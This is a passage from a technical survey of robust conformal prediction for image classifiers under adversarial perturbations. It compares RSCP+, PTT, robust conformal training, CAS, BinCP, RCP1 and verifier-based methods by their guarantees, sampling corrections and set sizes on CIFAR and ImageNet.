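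1. The defender calibrates the estimates at the slightly higher level 1 − α + 2β, so ŝ(X, Y) ≤ q with at least that probability.
2. The exact average s̄(X, Y) is at most ŝ(X, Y) + b, except with probability β.
3. The attack can raise the exact average from s̄(X, Y) to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(s̄(X, Y)) + r/σ).
4. The estimate ŝ(X′, Y) is at most s̄(X′, Y) + b, except with probability β.

Subtracting the two failure probabilities leaves a coverage of at least 1 − α for the rule that keeps every label with

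ŝ(x′, y) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(q + b) + r/σ ) + b.

The defender never has to compute ŝ(X, Y), but for the fourth step must draw the test noise after the attacker has chosen X′. An attacker who could predict the noise, for example because the software always used the same random seed, could choose an image whose noisy copies would give a misleading average.

### How a prediction set becomes trivial

The sampling term b enters the formula twice, before and after the shift by r/σ. With the same threshold of 0.80 and the same r/σ of 0.5, setting β to 0.001 raises the calibration level from 90% to 90.2%.

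| Noisy copies | Sampling term b | q + b | After the shift | Final cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact average | 0 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 4,096 | 0.029 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.116 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.09 |

With 256 copies the cut-off is above 1. No score exceeds 1, so the set contains every label for every image. With 1,024 copies the cut-off is 1.0001 before rounding, so the set still contains every label. With 4,096 copies it is 0.96, and the defender can exclude labels whose average probability is below about 0.04. The cut-off falls slowly because b is proportional to 1/√N, so halving b takes four times as many copies.

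With 256 copies and these settings, any threshold above about 0.64 gives the trivial set. This fits what Yan and colleagues found. When they combined the original scores with their correction, the sets contained every label on CIFAR10 (10 labels), CIFAR100 (100) and ImageNet (1,000).

One improvement is to replace Hoeffding's inequality in the fourth step. It allows for the worst possible spread of values, but the defender has the noisy copies of X′ and can measure how much their scores vary. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses this measured variance V and gives the margin

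√( 2V ln(2/β) / N ) + 7 ln(2/β) / ( 3(N − 1) ).

If a label's score hardly varies, the margin with 256 copies falls from 0.116 under Hoeffding's inequality to about 0.07 under Bernstein's, and the highest threshold at which the defender can still exclude a label rises from about 0.64 to 0.72. If the scores vary a lot, the Bernstein margin is larger than the Hoeffding margin. The second step still needs Hoeffding's inequality because the defender has no copies of the clean image to measure. Using Bernstein's inequality in the first step made little difference on the CIFAR datasets but a large one on ImageNet, where most of the 1,000 labels are implausible for any given image and probably have very stable scores.

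### Reshaping the score

Even without sampling error, adding r/σ makes the sets larger. How much larger depends on how many labels score just above the old threshold. Let F(t) be the share of clean images whose true label has a value of Φ⁻¹(s̄) no higher than t. Ordinary calibration picks a threshold τ with F(τ) = 90%. With the raised threshold, coverage of clean images is

F(τ + r/σ) ≈ 90% + F′(τ) × r/σ,

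where F′(τ) is the slope of F at the threshold. If true labels crowd together just above τ, the slope is steep and coverage overshoots the target by a lot. The overshoot is a cost because wrong labels fall in the same range and enter the set too. Yan and colleagues use the overshoot as an approximate measure of this cost and look for a score with a flatter slope.

Post-Training Transformation (PTT) reshapes the original score before smoothing. The bound of r/σ still holds, because it applies to every score between 0 and 1. Stretching the smoothed score around the threshold wouldn't help, because a function that spread the scores out tenfold would also multiply the effect of an attack by ten.

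PTT has two stages. It first replaces a score by its rank among the scores of a separate set of labelled examples, 500 in their experiments. A true label whose score is higher than 90% of those gets 0.90. The ranks of true labels are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution. The second stage applies a steep sigmoid to the rank u,

sigmoid( (u − 0.9) / T ), with T = 1/400.

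A rank of 0.89 becomes 0.02, a rank of 0.90 becomes 0.50, and a rank of 0.91 becomes 0.98. The transformed score is close to a yes-or-no answer to whether the label fits worse than 90% of true labels do. Averaging it over noise gives roughly the share of noisy copies on which the label fits that badly.

In ordinary conformal prediction, this transformation would have almost no effect, because it preserves the order of the scores apart from ties. It matters here because the average of the transformed scores is different from the transform of the average. Before smoothing, the slope at the threshold is 1 for the ranks and 4T = 0.01 after the sigmoid. (An appendix to the paper loses an inverse in this calculation and concludes that T should be large, but the main text and the experiments correctly use a small T.)

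The slope that matters is the one after smoothing, and PTT flattens it only indirectly. Yan and colleagues tested whether this works on an artificial problem with one-dimensional inputs and two labels, where they could calculate the results under some simplifying assumptions. With an attack radius of 0.01 and σ = 0.1, raising the threshold made coverage overshoot by 8 percentage points with the original score and by 2 with PTT. With σ = 0.01, equal to the attack radius, the average set had 1.62 labels with the original score and 0.92 with PTT, compared with 0.90 for ordinary conformal prediction.

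On CIFAR10, they isolated the effect of raising the threshold by running the uncorrected RSCP. Before they raised the threshold, the two scores gave sets of almost the same size. Raising it added 0.63 labels to the average set with the original score and 0.31 with PTT, which supports the argument about slopes.

PTT probably also helps by moving the threshold away from 1. Before smoothing, the transformed threshold is 0.50. If it stayed there after smoothing, the RSCP+ cut-off with 256 copies would be about 0.90, and the set would no longer be trivial. With PTT, the average CIFAR10 set under RSCP+ fell from all ten labels to 2.3. Adding the extra labelled examples to the calibration set for the original score still gave trivial sets, so those examples don't explain the gain. However, PTT doesn't guarantee smaller sets, and Yan and colleagues constructed a case where it may not help.

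### Training for small robust sets

The second remedy, Robust Conformal Training (RCT), changes the model. It builds on a 2021 method by Stutz and colleagues that includes conformal prediction in training. At each training step, the program splits a batch of images in two, computes a threshold from one half and forms prediction sets for the other. It then adjusts the network's weights to improve those sets.

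Training by gradient descent requires every step to respond smoothly to changes in the weights, but sorting scores and including or excluding a label are abrupt. The method therefore uses a smooth approximation to sorting and gives each label a degree of membership between 0 and 1:

c(x, y) = sigmoid( (threshold − score of y) / T ).

Here T is a separate constant that controls how sharp the boundary is. The training loss has one term that grows when the true label's membership is low and another that grows when the total membership of all labels exceeds a chosen size. RCT adds RSCP's averaging over noisy copies and its increase of r/σ in the threshold, so the network learns to produce small sets under the rule that the defender will use.

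Adding RCT to PTT reduced the average CIFAR100 set size by about 30% with the simple score and by 9% with the adaptive one. On CIFAR10, it made no difference with the simple score and made the sets slightly larger with the adaptive one. RCT also requires retraining, so it loses smoothing's main advantage, which is that it works with a model the defender can't change. Neither RCT nor PTT affects validity.

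### Using the whole distribution of noisy scores

RSCP's bound uses only the average of the noisy scores, so it has to allow for the least favourable score function with that average, one that jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary. Real scores often behave very differently, as the individual noisy scores show. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) give the extreme example of a model that returns a score of 0.55 for every noisy copy. Normal noise can reach every point, so the score must be 0.55 practically everywhere, and no attack can change the average. A bound based only on the average must still allow for 55% of the copies scoring 1 and the rest scoring 0, so with r/σ = 0.5 it would let the average rise to 0.73.

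Kumar and colleagues developed a bound to certify the confidence of classifiers. Zargarbashi and colleagues brought it into conformal prediction in 2024 as CDF-aware sets (CAS). The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives the share of noisy scores at or below each level.

The idea is to apply the half-space argument to many yes-or-no questions. Choose levels t₁ < t₂ < … < tₘ, with tₘ = 1, and let pⱼ be the share of noisy copies of x that score above tⱼ. An attack of size r can raise each share to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) + r/σ). The average score is the area under the curve of these shares, so adding up the strips between levels gives

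s̄(x′, y) ≤ t₁ + Σ (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ) × Φ( Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) + r/σ ),

where the sum runs from j = 1 to m − 1. Replacing + r/σ with − r/σ and rounding scores down instead of up gives a lower bound.

If half the noisy copies of a calibration image score 0.70 and the other half score 0.90, their average is 0.80. RSCP's bound lets that average rise to 0.91. CAS gives a tighter bound with levels at 0.70, 0.90 and 1. Every copy scores at least 0.70. The attack can raise the share scoring above 0.70 from 0.50 to 0.69, but the share scoring above 0.90 stays at zero. The CAS bound on the average is therefore 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.69, or about 0.84.

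With exact shares and very fine levels, the CAS bound is never worse than the bound from the average. As a share p grows, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ) grows more and more slowly, so averaging this function over the levels can't give more than applying it once to the average share. The two bounds agree when every noisy score is either 0 or 1. With only a few levels, rounding can make the CAS bound slightly looser, so Zargarbashi and colleagues call it tighter in practice and note that a defender could combine both kinds of information.

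CAS also needs a correction for sampling. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality puts a band of constant width around the whole estimated curve, with half-width √(ln(2/η)/(2N)) for a failure probability η. This is almost the same as the Hoeffding margin for a single average, so estimating the curve's shape requires hardly any additional copies.

Zargarbashi and colleagues do bound the error on every calibration example. They divide half of a total failure probability among the calibration examples and the other half among the labels of the test image, and they raise the calibration target by the total. With 1,000 calibration examples and a total of 1%, the band around each calibration example's curve may fail with probability 0.0005%. The half-width of the band is then 0.025 with 10,000 noisy copies and 0.16 with 256. In the example above, the correction with 10,000 copies raises the bound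 only from 0.84 to 0.85.

This works better when the defender bounds scores during calibration than at test time. Calibration uses only true labels, whose noisy scores are often spread out, so the curve carries much more information than the average. At test time, most candidate labels are wrong, and their scores are packed close to 1. A Bernstein margin around the average narrows when scores barely vary, but the band doesn't, so it is wider than necessary for these labels. The lower bounds on their scores then fall too far, and the wrong labels enter the set.

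Zargarbashi and colleagues compared the two bounds on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a dataset of linked documents, and CAS gave smaller sets at every radius. They left the sampling correction out of most of these comparisons because RSCP had none. When they added one to both methods on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 copies per image, RSCP's sets grew to include almost all ten labels at larger radii, while CAS's sets stayed small.

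The approach also works with noise that isn't normally distributed. For binary data, the defender flips zeros and ones at random, with separate probabilities so that data consisting mostly of zeros stays that way. The possible noisy inputs then fall into groups instead of being divided by a flat boundary. Within each group, the ratio between a noisy input's probability under the clean input and its probability under the perturbed input is constant. The worst score function gives 1 to the groups with the most favourable ratios until its average reaches the known value. If the attacker may add up to a bits and delete up to d, there are only a + d + 1 groups, so the calculation takes milliseconds.

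Computing the noisy scores takes far longer, since the model must run on every copy. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that CAS's prediction sets grow considerably when it uses fewer than about 2,000 copies per image. CAS also computes a separate bound for each calibration example, which they later showed with another method to be unnecessary.

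## Can one certificate replace a bound on every score?

CAS needs a separate bound for each calibration example because it uses the shape of that example's noisy scores. If the defender first reduces every noisy score to a yes or a no, that shape is gone, and one bound is enough for the whole procedure. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's BinCP (binarized conformal prediction) uses this idea. A second method from 2025, RCP1, certifies the coverage probability instead of the scores and runs the model on only one noisy copy of each input.

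### BinCP: counting noisy copies

In BinCP, a label passes if its score is no higher than a cut-off τ on at least a share p of the noisy copies. The defender chooses p, for example 0.6, and calibration sets τ.

1. For each calibration example, add noise many times and score every copy with the true label. Record tᵢ, the lowest value that at least 60% of these scores do not exceed.
2. Sort the n recorded values and take as τ the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
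3. Lower the required share from p to p′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).
4. For a received input x′, keep every label for which at least a share p′ of the noisy copies score τ or less.

The values tᵢ are nonconformity scores, so ordinary conformal prediction applies to them. With probability at least 1 − α, at least 60% of the noisy copies of the clean test image give the true label a score of τ or less. Whether a copy meets this threshold is a yes-or-no function of the noisy image, so the bound on smoothed functions limits how far an attack can reduce the share of copies that meet it. With r/σ = 0.5, that share can fall from 0.60 to no less than Φ(0.25 − 0.5), or about 0.40. The true label therefore stays in the set if the defender requires only 40% of the copies to meet the threshold.

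Only step 3 uses a certificate. Bounding every calibration example would give the same sets, because the function that lowers the share is increasing and so keeps the examples in the same order. Bounding every test label would also give the same sets, because raising a label's share by the largest possible amount and comparing it with 0.60 is equivalent to comparing the original share with 0.40. This equivalence requires the upper and lower bounds to cancel exactly, which Zargarbashi and Bojchevski prove for normal noise, uniform noise and random flips of binary data.

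RSCP also used one shift for every input, but it did not account for how the noisy scores were spread. BinCP uses yes-or-no outcomes, whose average determines their whole distribution, so it can use one shift for every input without losing information about the spread.

### Choosing the share or the cut-off

The defender can also fix the cut-off τ in advance and calibrate the share. The defender computes the share of each calibration example's noisy copies that score τ or less, then sets the required share to the highest value that at least (n + 1)(1 − α) of the examples reach. If the noisy scores have continuous, strictly increasing distributions, the two versions agree, so calibrating τ for p = 0.6 and then calibrating the share for that τ gives 0.6 again. Fixing the share is probably safer in practice, since a badly chosen τ could make the required share so low that an attack could bring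 it close to zero.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski used p = 0.6 for images and found that small changes to p made no difference. They used p = 0.9 for their network of linked documents, because the certificate for random bit flips drops steeply as p falls.

Counting also removes the requirement that scores lie between 0 and 1. An average has no useful bound if a few noisy copies can have arbitrarily large scores, but a share of the copies is always between 0 and 1. BinCP can therefore use a network's raw outputs as scores, although in the paper's experiments they did not produce smaller sets than the simple score.

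When the share is fixed, BinCP's prediction sets depend only on the order of the scores. Any strictly increasing transformation changes τ and the noisy scores in the same way, so the sets stay the same. The score transformation that stopped RSCP+ from producing trivial sets would therefore have almost no effect on BinCP.

### The sampling correction

The defender still has to estimate shares from a finite number of noisy copies. For yes-or-no outcomes, the exact Clopper–Pearson confidence interval is much narrower than Hoeffding's when the share is near 0 or 1. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski otherwise account for sampling errors much as CAS does.

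Suppose there are 1,000 calibration examples, ten labels, 150 noisy copies and a total failure probability of 1%. If 60% of the copies pass, the defender can conclude only that the true share is at least about 42%, and the certificate lowers that bound to 24%. The defender must also allow for error in the test shares, so a label stays in the set if it passes on 16 or more of the 150 copies. If the shares were known exactly, the label would have to pass on 40% of copies. Allowing for sampling error lowers the threshold considerably, but the sets can still exclude clearly wrong labels. A label that passes on no copies has a true share of at most 7%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would allow almost 20%.

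BinCP accepts any certificate for yes-or-no functions, so it can sometimes avoid sampling. If the attack budget limits the total of all pixel changes, the defender can compute each share exactly by using a form of uniform noise, so no correction is needed.

### RCP1: one noisy copy per input

BinCP must run the model many times because it estimates a share for each input. Zargarbashi and colleagues dropped this estimate in RCP1. The defender adds noise once to each calibration input, scores the result and takes the threshold q as usual, but at a nominal level 1 − α′ higher than the desired 1 − α. At test time the defender adds fresh noise δ to the received input x′ and keeps every label with s(x′ + δ, y) ≤ q.

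The proof concerns the probability that the set contains the true label, and it never asks how far any particular score can move.

1. Independent noise preserves exchangeability. On clean inputs, the set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α′, averaged over the data and all the noise.
2. Now hold everything fixed except the test noise: the calibration examples, their noise, and the clean test example. Let β be the probability, over the test noise alone, that the true label scores q or less. Some images have a β near 1 and others a much lower one, but by step 1 the average of β is at least 1 − α′.
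3. With q fixed, "the true label scores q or less" is a yes-or-no function of the noisy image. After an attack of size r, its probability is at least c(β) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ ).
4. Coverage under attack is therefore at least the average of c(β) over images. Because c is convex, this average is at least c evaluated at the average β, which is Jensen's inequality. Because c is increasing, that in turn is at least c(1 − α′).

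The defender then chooses α′ so that c(1 − α′) = 1 − α.

Step 4 of the proof needs c to be convex because conformal prediction controls only the average of β, while the attack acts on each image separately. Suppose half the images have β = 1 and half have β = 0.8, so the average is 0.9. With r/σ = 0.5, an attack can reduce coverage to 63% in the second group but can't affect the first, which leaves 82% overall. This is above the formula's lower bound of c(0.9), or 78%. If c were concave, overall coverage for images with unequal β could fall below the bound, and the proof would fail.

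To see why c is convex, consider the worst yes-or-no function with a given β, the one whose share of yeses falls furthest under attack. It says yes first on the noisy images that the attack makes much rarer. Raising β forces it to add noisy images that the attack makes less rare, and eventually ones that the attack makes more common. Each increase in β therefore adds more to the share that survives than the previous one did. For normal noise, the slope of c at β is

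exp( (r/σ) × Φ⁻¹(β) − (r/σ)²/2 ),

which grows with β. With r/σ = 0.5 it is 0.88 at β = 0.5 and 1.67 at β = 0.9. Zargarbashi and colleagues prove convexity for other kinds of noise as well.

The argument depends only on whether the true answer is in the set, so it also applies to scores with no upper limit and to regression, where the set is an interval.

### The raised level and the calibration set it needs

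Solving for the nominal level gives

1 − α′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ ).

For 90% robust coverage with r/σ = 0.5, the nominal level is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) + 0.5) = Φ(1.28 + 0.5) = Φ(1.78), or 96.3%. The threshold is finite only if n + 1 is at least 1/α′, where α′ is one minus the nominal level.

| r/σ | Nominal level for 90% robust coverage | Calibration examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 26 |
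| 1 | 98.9% | 88 |
| 1.5 | 99.73% | about 370 |
| 2 | 99.95% | about 1,940 |

At r/σ = 3 the requirement exceeds 100,000. These are the minimum numbers for a finite threshold, and a defender who barely meets them has to use the largest calibration score, which may be so high that hardly any label fails. (The published pseudocode computes the raised level but then takes the quantile at the original α. Code that followed it literally would guarantee only 78% coverage at r/σ = 0.5.)

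Zargarbashi and colleagues write that the size of the calibration set does not ultimately affect performance, but their results suggest that it does at larger radii. On CIFAR10 they calibrated on about 205 images with σ = 0.5. At r = 0.5, where 88 images suffice, the sets averaged 5.3 labels. At r = 0.75, where about 370 are necessary, every set contained all ten labels. With σ = 0.25, every set already contained all ten at r = 0.37, where σ = 0.5 gave an average of 4.5. More noise helps here because it lowers r/σ. More calibration images would also help.

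BinCP's calibration level stays close to 90% whatever the radius, so it avoids this problem, but its required share shrinks as the radius grows. In the earlier example with 150 copies, raising r/σ to 2 lowers the required share from 24% to 1.4%. A label that passes on no copies could still have a true share of up to 7%, which is above the required 1.4%, so every label stays in the set. A large radius therefore requires more noisy copies for BinCP and more calibration examples for RCP1.

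RCP1's formula is also pessimistic when β varies widely across images. In the extreme case, 90% of images have β = 1 and 10% have β = 0. No attack of finite radius can change either value, so coverage stays at 90% even without raising the level. RCP1's formula can't account for this, because one noisy copy per calibration image isn't enough to determine that image's β.

### What the attacker must not know

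The proof holds the model, the clean image, the true label, the threshold and the calibration noise fixed, so it still applies if the attacker knows all of them. As with RSCP+, however, the defender must draw the test noise after the attacker has chosen x′. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows this noise in advance can break coverage. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* adds that, for the same kind of procedure, the defender needs new noise for every query but doesn't have to keep one random seed secret forever.

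The guarantee also covers only a single query. Suppose the prediction set for a particular attacked image contains the true label with probability 80%. An attacker who can submit the image ten times, with fresh noise each time, has an 89% chance of getting at least one set that misses the label. A system that lets users retry until they get an answer they like would need protection against repeated attempts.

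RCP1 gives up the containment property, which BinCP keeps when it has exact shares. RCP1 guarantees only that attacked images are covered often enough on average. A label in the clean image's set can drop out under attack. It can even drop out when a user submits the same unaltered photograph again, because the noise is different each time. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that the set size for a given image varied considerably more with RCP1 than with BinCP, though this variation doesn't affect average coverage.

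### From missed labels to other errors

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from missed labels to any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as a setting λ becomes more cautious. For example, the loss can be the share of car pixels that a program fails to mark in a street scene, where a more cautious λ marks a larger area. The ordinary method picks the least cautious λ for which the losses on the n calibration examples, plus 1 for the unseen test example, total at most α(n + 1). The expected loss on a new example is then at most α.

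Zargarbashi and colleagues made this robust in the same way as coverage. The defender adds noise once to each input and calibrates to the stricter target

Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ ).

The expected loss under attack is then at most α. The proof uses an upper bound on the loss, where the coverage proof used a lower bound on coverage. This upper bound is concave, so Jensen's inequality again gives a bound in the direction required.

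They tested this on street scenes with a tolerated loss of 15%, r = 0.06 and σ = 0.25, which makes the stricter target about 10%. With ordinary calibration, the program missed 14.0% of car pixels on average and marked 8.3% of the image. With robust calibration, it missed 8.3% of car pixels and marked 11.0% of the image. These figures come from one run with 100 calibration images, and the losses varied widely between images, so they are better read as a demonstration than as a precise measure of how much more area robust calibration marks.

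*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses robust risk control to calibrate low-compute substitutes for certificates, and it offers a way to avoid the loss from Jensen's inequality. The defender runs many noisy copies of each calibration example, estimates how often each example produces an error, and bounds the worst case for each example before averaging. Suppose 5% of examples always produce an error under noise and the rest never do. An attack can't change this, so the worst-case average stays at 5%. With one copy per example, the defender would see the same 5% but would have to allow for a rise to 12.6% at r/σ = 0.5. The extra runs happen once, during calibration, and each new input still needs just one noisy copy for the calibrated decision. The defender must draw fresh noise to check the chosen λ, because reusing the copies used to choose it would make the estimated risk too low.

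## How much larger and slower are robust prediction sets?

All the methods described so far restore coverage, so a user has to choose between them by set size and running time. On CIFAR10, which has ten labels, published average set sizes at a 90% coverage target range from about 1.5 labels to all ten. This variation depends partly on the attacker's radius, but often more on the network, the noise and the number of noisy copies.

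### Where the extra labels come from

Some of the extra labels are ones the model would put in the ordinary set of at least one image within the ball. A tighter bound can't remove these labels, but a network whose outputs change less within the ball would.

The rest come from loose bounds and, in smoothing methods, from the allowance for sampling error and the model's lower accuracy on noisy images. The lower accuracy makes the sets larger even before the calculation accounts for an attack.

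Coverage above the target is mostly a symptom of these costs, and a useful one because it is easy to measure.

### Sampling error in RSCP+

Yan and colleagues found that RSCP+ with its original scores produced only trivial sets containing every label, which means 10 labels on CIFAR10, 100 on CIFAR100 and 1,000 on ImageNet. They used 256 noisy copies of each image, a radius of 0.125 on both CIFAR datasets and 0.25 on ImageNet, and a noise level of twice the radius.

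Reshaping the score with PTT cut the average set size to 2.29 labels on CIFAR10 and 26.1 on CIFAR100. Robust training cut the CIFAR100 average further, to 18.3. On ImageNet, PTT alone still gave all 1,000 labels with the simple score and an average of 94.7 with the adaptive one. The simple score gave a usable average, 59.1 labels, only when Yan and colleagues also switched to Bernstein's inequality.

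More copies help, but less each time. On CIFAR10 with PTT, the averages were:

| Noisy copies per image | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average set size | 2.29 | 2.09 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.82 |

The first doubling of the number of copies shrinks the set by 0.20 labels, and the last by only 0.05. Extending this trend with the square-root rule for the sampling margin suggests a set of about 1.7 labels with unlimited copies, so sampling error would account for roughly 0.6 of the 2.29 labels. Raising the threshold to allow for the attack added about 0.3 labels in the uncorrected version of the method, which leaves about 1.4 for the ordinary set. By this rough split, the defender's estimation error added about twice as many labels as the allowance for the attack.

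The sampling correction also enlarges CAS's sets more as the radius grows. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured the sets with and without the correction when the attacker can alter every calibration image, which they note is equivalent to calibration-time protection against altered test images. The correction raised the average set size from 2.47 labels to 3.17 at a radius of 0.12, and from 4.48 to 7.32 at 0.25. The correction for altered calibration data includes an additional margin, so the increase is probably smaller in the usual setting.

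On ImageNet, the difference between CAS and BinCP comes from the correction for sampling error. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that the two methods gave similar sets without it. With the correction and 2,000 copies, CAS returned all 1,000 labels at a 90% target, so they had to lower the target to 85% to compare the methods. BinCP's corrected sets stayed close to its uncorrected ones. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski suspect that CAS does worse because of the number of labels, since the correction divides its failure probability among all of them.

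### Loose bounds from verifiers

Verifiers need no noisy copies, so sampling error and noise don't affect their results. Jeary and colleagues attacked every test image with projected gradient descent and compared three kinds of sets at a 90% coverage target. They used a radius of 0.03 on CIFAR10 and 0.02 on the other two datasets.

| Dataset (labels) | Ordinary: attacked coverage | Ordinary: set size | VRCP-I: attacked coverage | VRCP-I: set size | VRCP-C: attacked coverage | VRCP-C: set size |
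|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (10) | 87.8% | 1.72 | 98.6% | 4.45 | 99.5% | 5.02 |
| CIFAR100 (100) | 89.0% | 6.70 | 97.1% | 22.5 | 98.3% | 23.7 |
| TinyImageNet (200) | 88.6% | 38.2 | 95.8% | 72.5 | 96.5% | 77.8 |

These attacks did little damage. On CIFAR10 they reduced the coverage of ordinary prediction sets from 90% to 87.8%, and protecting against that loss made the sets 2.6 times as large. A user who was confident that no worse attack existed could have restored 90% coverage with a slightly higher threshold. The verifier also guards against attacks that nobody has found, many of which probably don't exist.

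VRCP-C gives a way to check this. If its bounds were exact and the attacker always found the worst image in the ball, the attacked test score would have the same distribution as the worst-case calibration scores, and coverage would be almost exactly 90%. It was 99.5%, so either the bounds were loose or the attack fell well short of the worst case. At such a small radius, a hundred attack steps should come fairly close to the worst case, so loose bounds seem more likely. However, Jeary and colleagues used only incomplete verifiers, so their results can't fully separate looseness from real ambiguity.

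A second experiment also suggests that loose bounds enlarge the sets. On CIFAR10, Jeary and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel value by up to 0.001 instead of limiting the Euclidean distance. Ordinary coverage fell about as far as under the Euclidean limit, to 87.2%, but the VRCP-I sets averaged only 2.26 labels, about half as many. If real ambiguity were the main reason for large sets, two attacks that do similar damage should need sets of similar size. More likely, the verifier's bounds are tighter for per-pixel limits.

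Robustness makes regression intervals longer. In a simulated task where agents try to reach a landmark while avoiding an adversary, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell to 74.5% when each input could change by up to 0.04. VRCP-I raised coverage to 98.5%, with intervals 74% longer. In another task, where an adversary pushes an agent away from a landmark, ordinary coverage fell only to 84.1%, and the VRCP-I intervals were 23% longer. When each input could change by at most 0.01, the VRCP-I intervals were 26% longer in the first task and 7% longer in the second.

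### How the sets grow with the radius

CAS, BinCP and RCP1 can be compared more directly, because the same research group tested all three on CIFAR10 with a ResNet-110 trained on noisy images. CAS and BinCP used 2,000 noisy copies of each image in the group's standard setup, and RCP1 used one. The target coverage was 90%, and the score was one minus the predicted probability.

| Radius | CAS, σ = 0.25 | BinCP, σ = 0.25 | RCP1, σ = 0.25 | CAS, σ = 0.5 | BinCP, σ = 0.5 | RCP1, σ = 0.5 |
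|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.05 | 1.84 | 2.16 | 2.77 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| 0.12 | 2.18 | 1.95 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.56 | 2.94 |
| 0.25 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 4.18 | 3.27 | 2.84 | 3.74 |
| 0.37 | 3.87 | 2.86 | 10 | 3.72 | 3.18 | 4.50 |
| 0.50 | 7.82 | 3.48 | 10 | 4.22 | 3.52 | 5.30 |
| 0.75 | – | – | 10 | 5.71 | 4.29 | 10 |

BinCP produces the smallest sets in every row. RCP1 does surprisingly well at small radii with strong noise. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.06, its sets are smaller than those of CAS, which runs the model 2,000 times as often.

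A higher coverage target enlarges CAS's prediction sets far more than BinCP's. At a radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.25, moving from 90% to 95% coverage raises the average set size from 2.79 to 6.75 labels for CAS, but only from 2.39 to 3.30 for BinCP. A stricter target moves the threshold towards the end of the score range, where CAS's sampling margin lets it exclude few labels.

More noise makes the prediction sets larger even when the ratio r/σ stays the same. The certificates of all three methods depend only on this ratio, so any change in set size at a fixed ratio must come from the network and the noisy images. At a ratio of about 0.5, the average BinCP set has 1.48 labels for a radius of 0.06, 1.95 for 0.12 and 2.84 for 0.25. Because the certificate is practically the same in all three cases, the increase of about 1.4 labels from the smallest radius to the largest comes from classifying noisier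 images with a network trained for them.

A defender who chooses σ = 0.5 to prepare for large attacks therefore gets larger sets at small radii, averaging 2.43 labels at a radius of 0.06, compared with 1.48 for σ = 0.12. The network also has to be trained with the same σ that is used for smoothing. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski trained a network with σ = 0.12 but smoothed with σ = 0.25, BinCP averaged 4.91 labels at a radius of 0.06, compared with 1.84 for a network trained at σ = 0.25. With the same mismatch, CAS returned all ten labels.

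### What the surplus coverage buys

With σ = 0.25 and about 98% coverage on clean images, RCP1 protects up to a radius of 0.18 with an average of 3.32 labels per set, CAS up to 0.25 with 2.79, and BinCP up to 0.37 with 2.86. CAS and BinCP therefore have sets of about the same size for a given clean coverage, but BinCP converts the surplus coverage into a larger radius. RCP1 has larger sets and a smaller radius than either, because its certificate has to allow for every possible distribution of errors across images, and because a score from one noisy copy separates right labels from wrong ones less well than a proportion computed over 2,000 copies.

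For RCP1, surplus coverage is the whole cost of the radius, because the method is ordinary conformal prediction on noisy images at a raised level. The user can trade the radius against the target, as three settings in the results of Zargarbashi and colleagues show (all with σ = 0.5):

- a target of 85% at a radius of 0.37 gives 3.62 labels
- a target of 90% at a radius of 0.25 gives 3.70 labels
- a target of 95% at a radius of 0.06 gives 3.74 labels

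All three raise the nominal level to about 96%, so they are nearly the same procedure, and the small differences between them come mostly from chance and from rounding the level. With the same noise, the sets grow faster as coverage nears 100%. Going from 92% to about 97% coverage on clean images adds one label, and going from there to 99% adds another 1.6.

### When the sets become trivial

The averages in the table grow gradually and then jump to ten. For RCP1, the jump comes when the calibration set is too small for the raised level. With about 205 calibration images, the largest usable r/σ is roughly 1.3 for a 90% target, 0.94 for a 95% target, and 1.55 for an 85% target. The experimental results are consistent with these limits. At σ = 0.5, the 95% sets become trivial at a radius of 0.5 (r/σ = 1), while the 85% sets still average 6.28 labels at a radius of 0.75 (r/σ = 1.5).

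BinCP reaches its limit at a higher ratio of radius to σ, when there are too few noisy copies to exclude even a label that passes on none of them. With 200 calibration images, ten labels, 2,000 copies and a total failure probability of 1%, this happens at a ratio of about 2.7. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's results with the adaptive score are consistent with this. With σ = 0.12, their sets contain 2.51 labels on average at a radius of 0.25 (a ratio of about 2.1) and all ten at a radius of 0.37 (a ratio of about 3.1).

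Using more copies to get a larger ratio soon becomes impractical. By the same calculation, a ratio of 3 takes more than 4,000 copies per image and a ratio of 4 takes more than 100,000. The only practical way to certify a much larger radius is to add more noise, which makes every set larger.

On ImageNet, the average set size may not show how many sets are useful, so Zargarbashi and colleagues also count small sets. They give the example of a method that returns one label for half the images and all 1,000 for the rest. Most users would prefer it to a method that always returns 100 labels, even though its average is far larger. With a ResNet-50 network and a radius of 0.06, RCP1's sets averaged 14.0 labels, but 43% had at most five labels and 14% had at most one. At a radius of 0.12, the average rose to 18.2 and these shares fell to 38% and 12%.

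### Who pays, and when

The methods also differ in whether they do the extra computation once, during calibration, or at every query. In this table, N is the number of noisy copies.

| Method | Calibration, per example | Each new input |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 1 model run | 1 model run |
| VRCP-I | 1 model run | verifier bounds for every label |
| VRCP-C | verifier bound for the true label | 1 model run |
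| Lipschitz network | 1 model run, after special training | 1 model run |
| RSCP+ | N model runs | N model runs |
| CAS, calibration-time version | N model runs and one certificate | N model runs |
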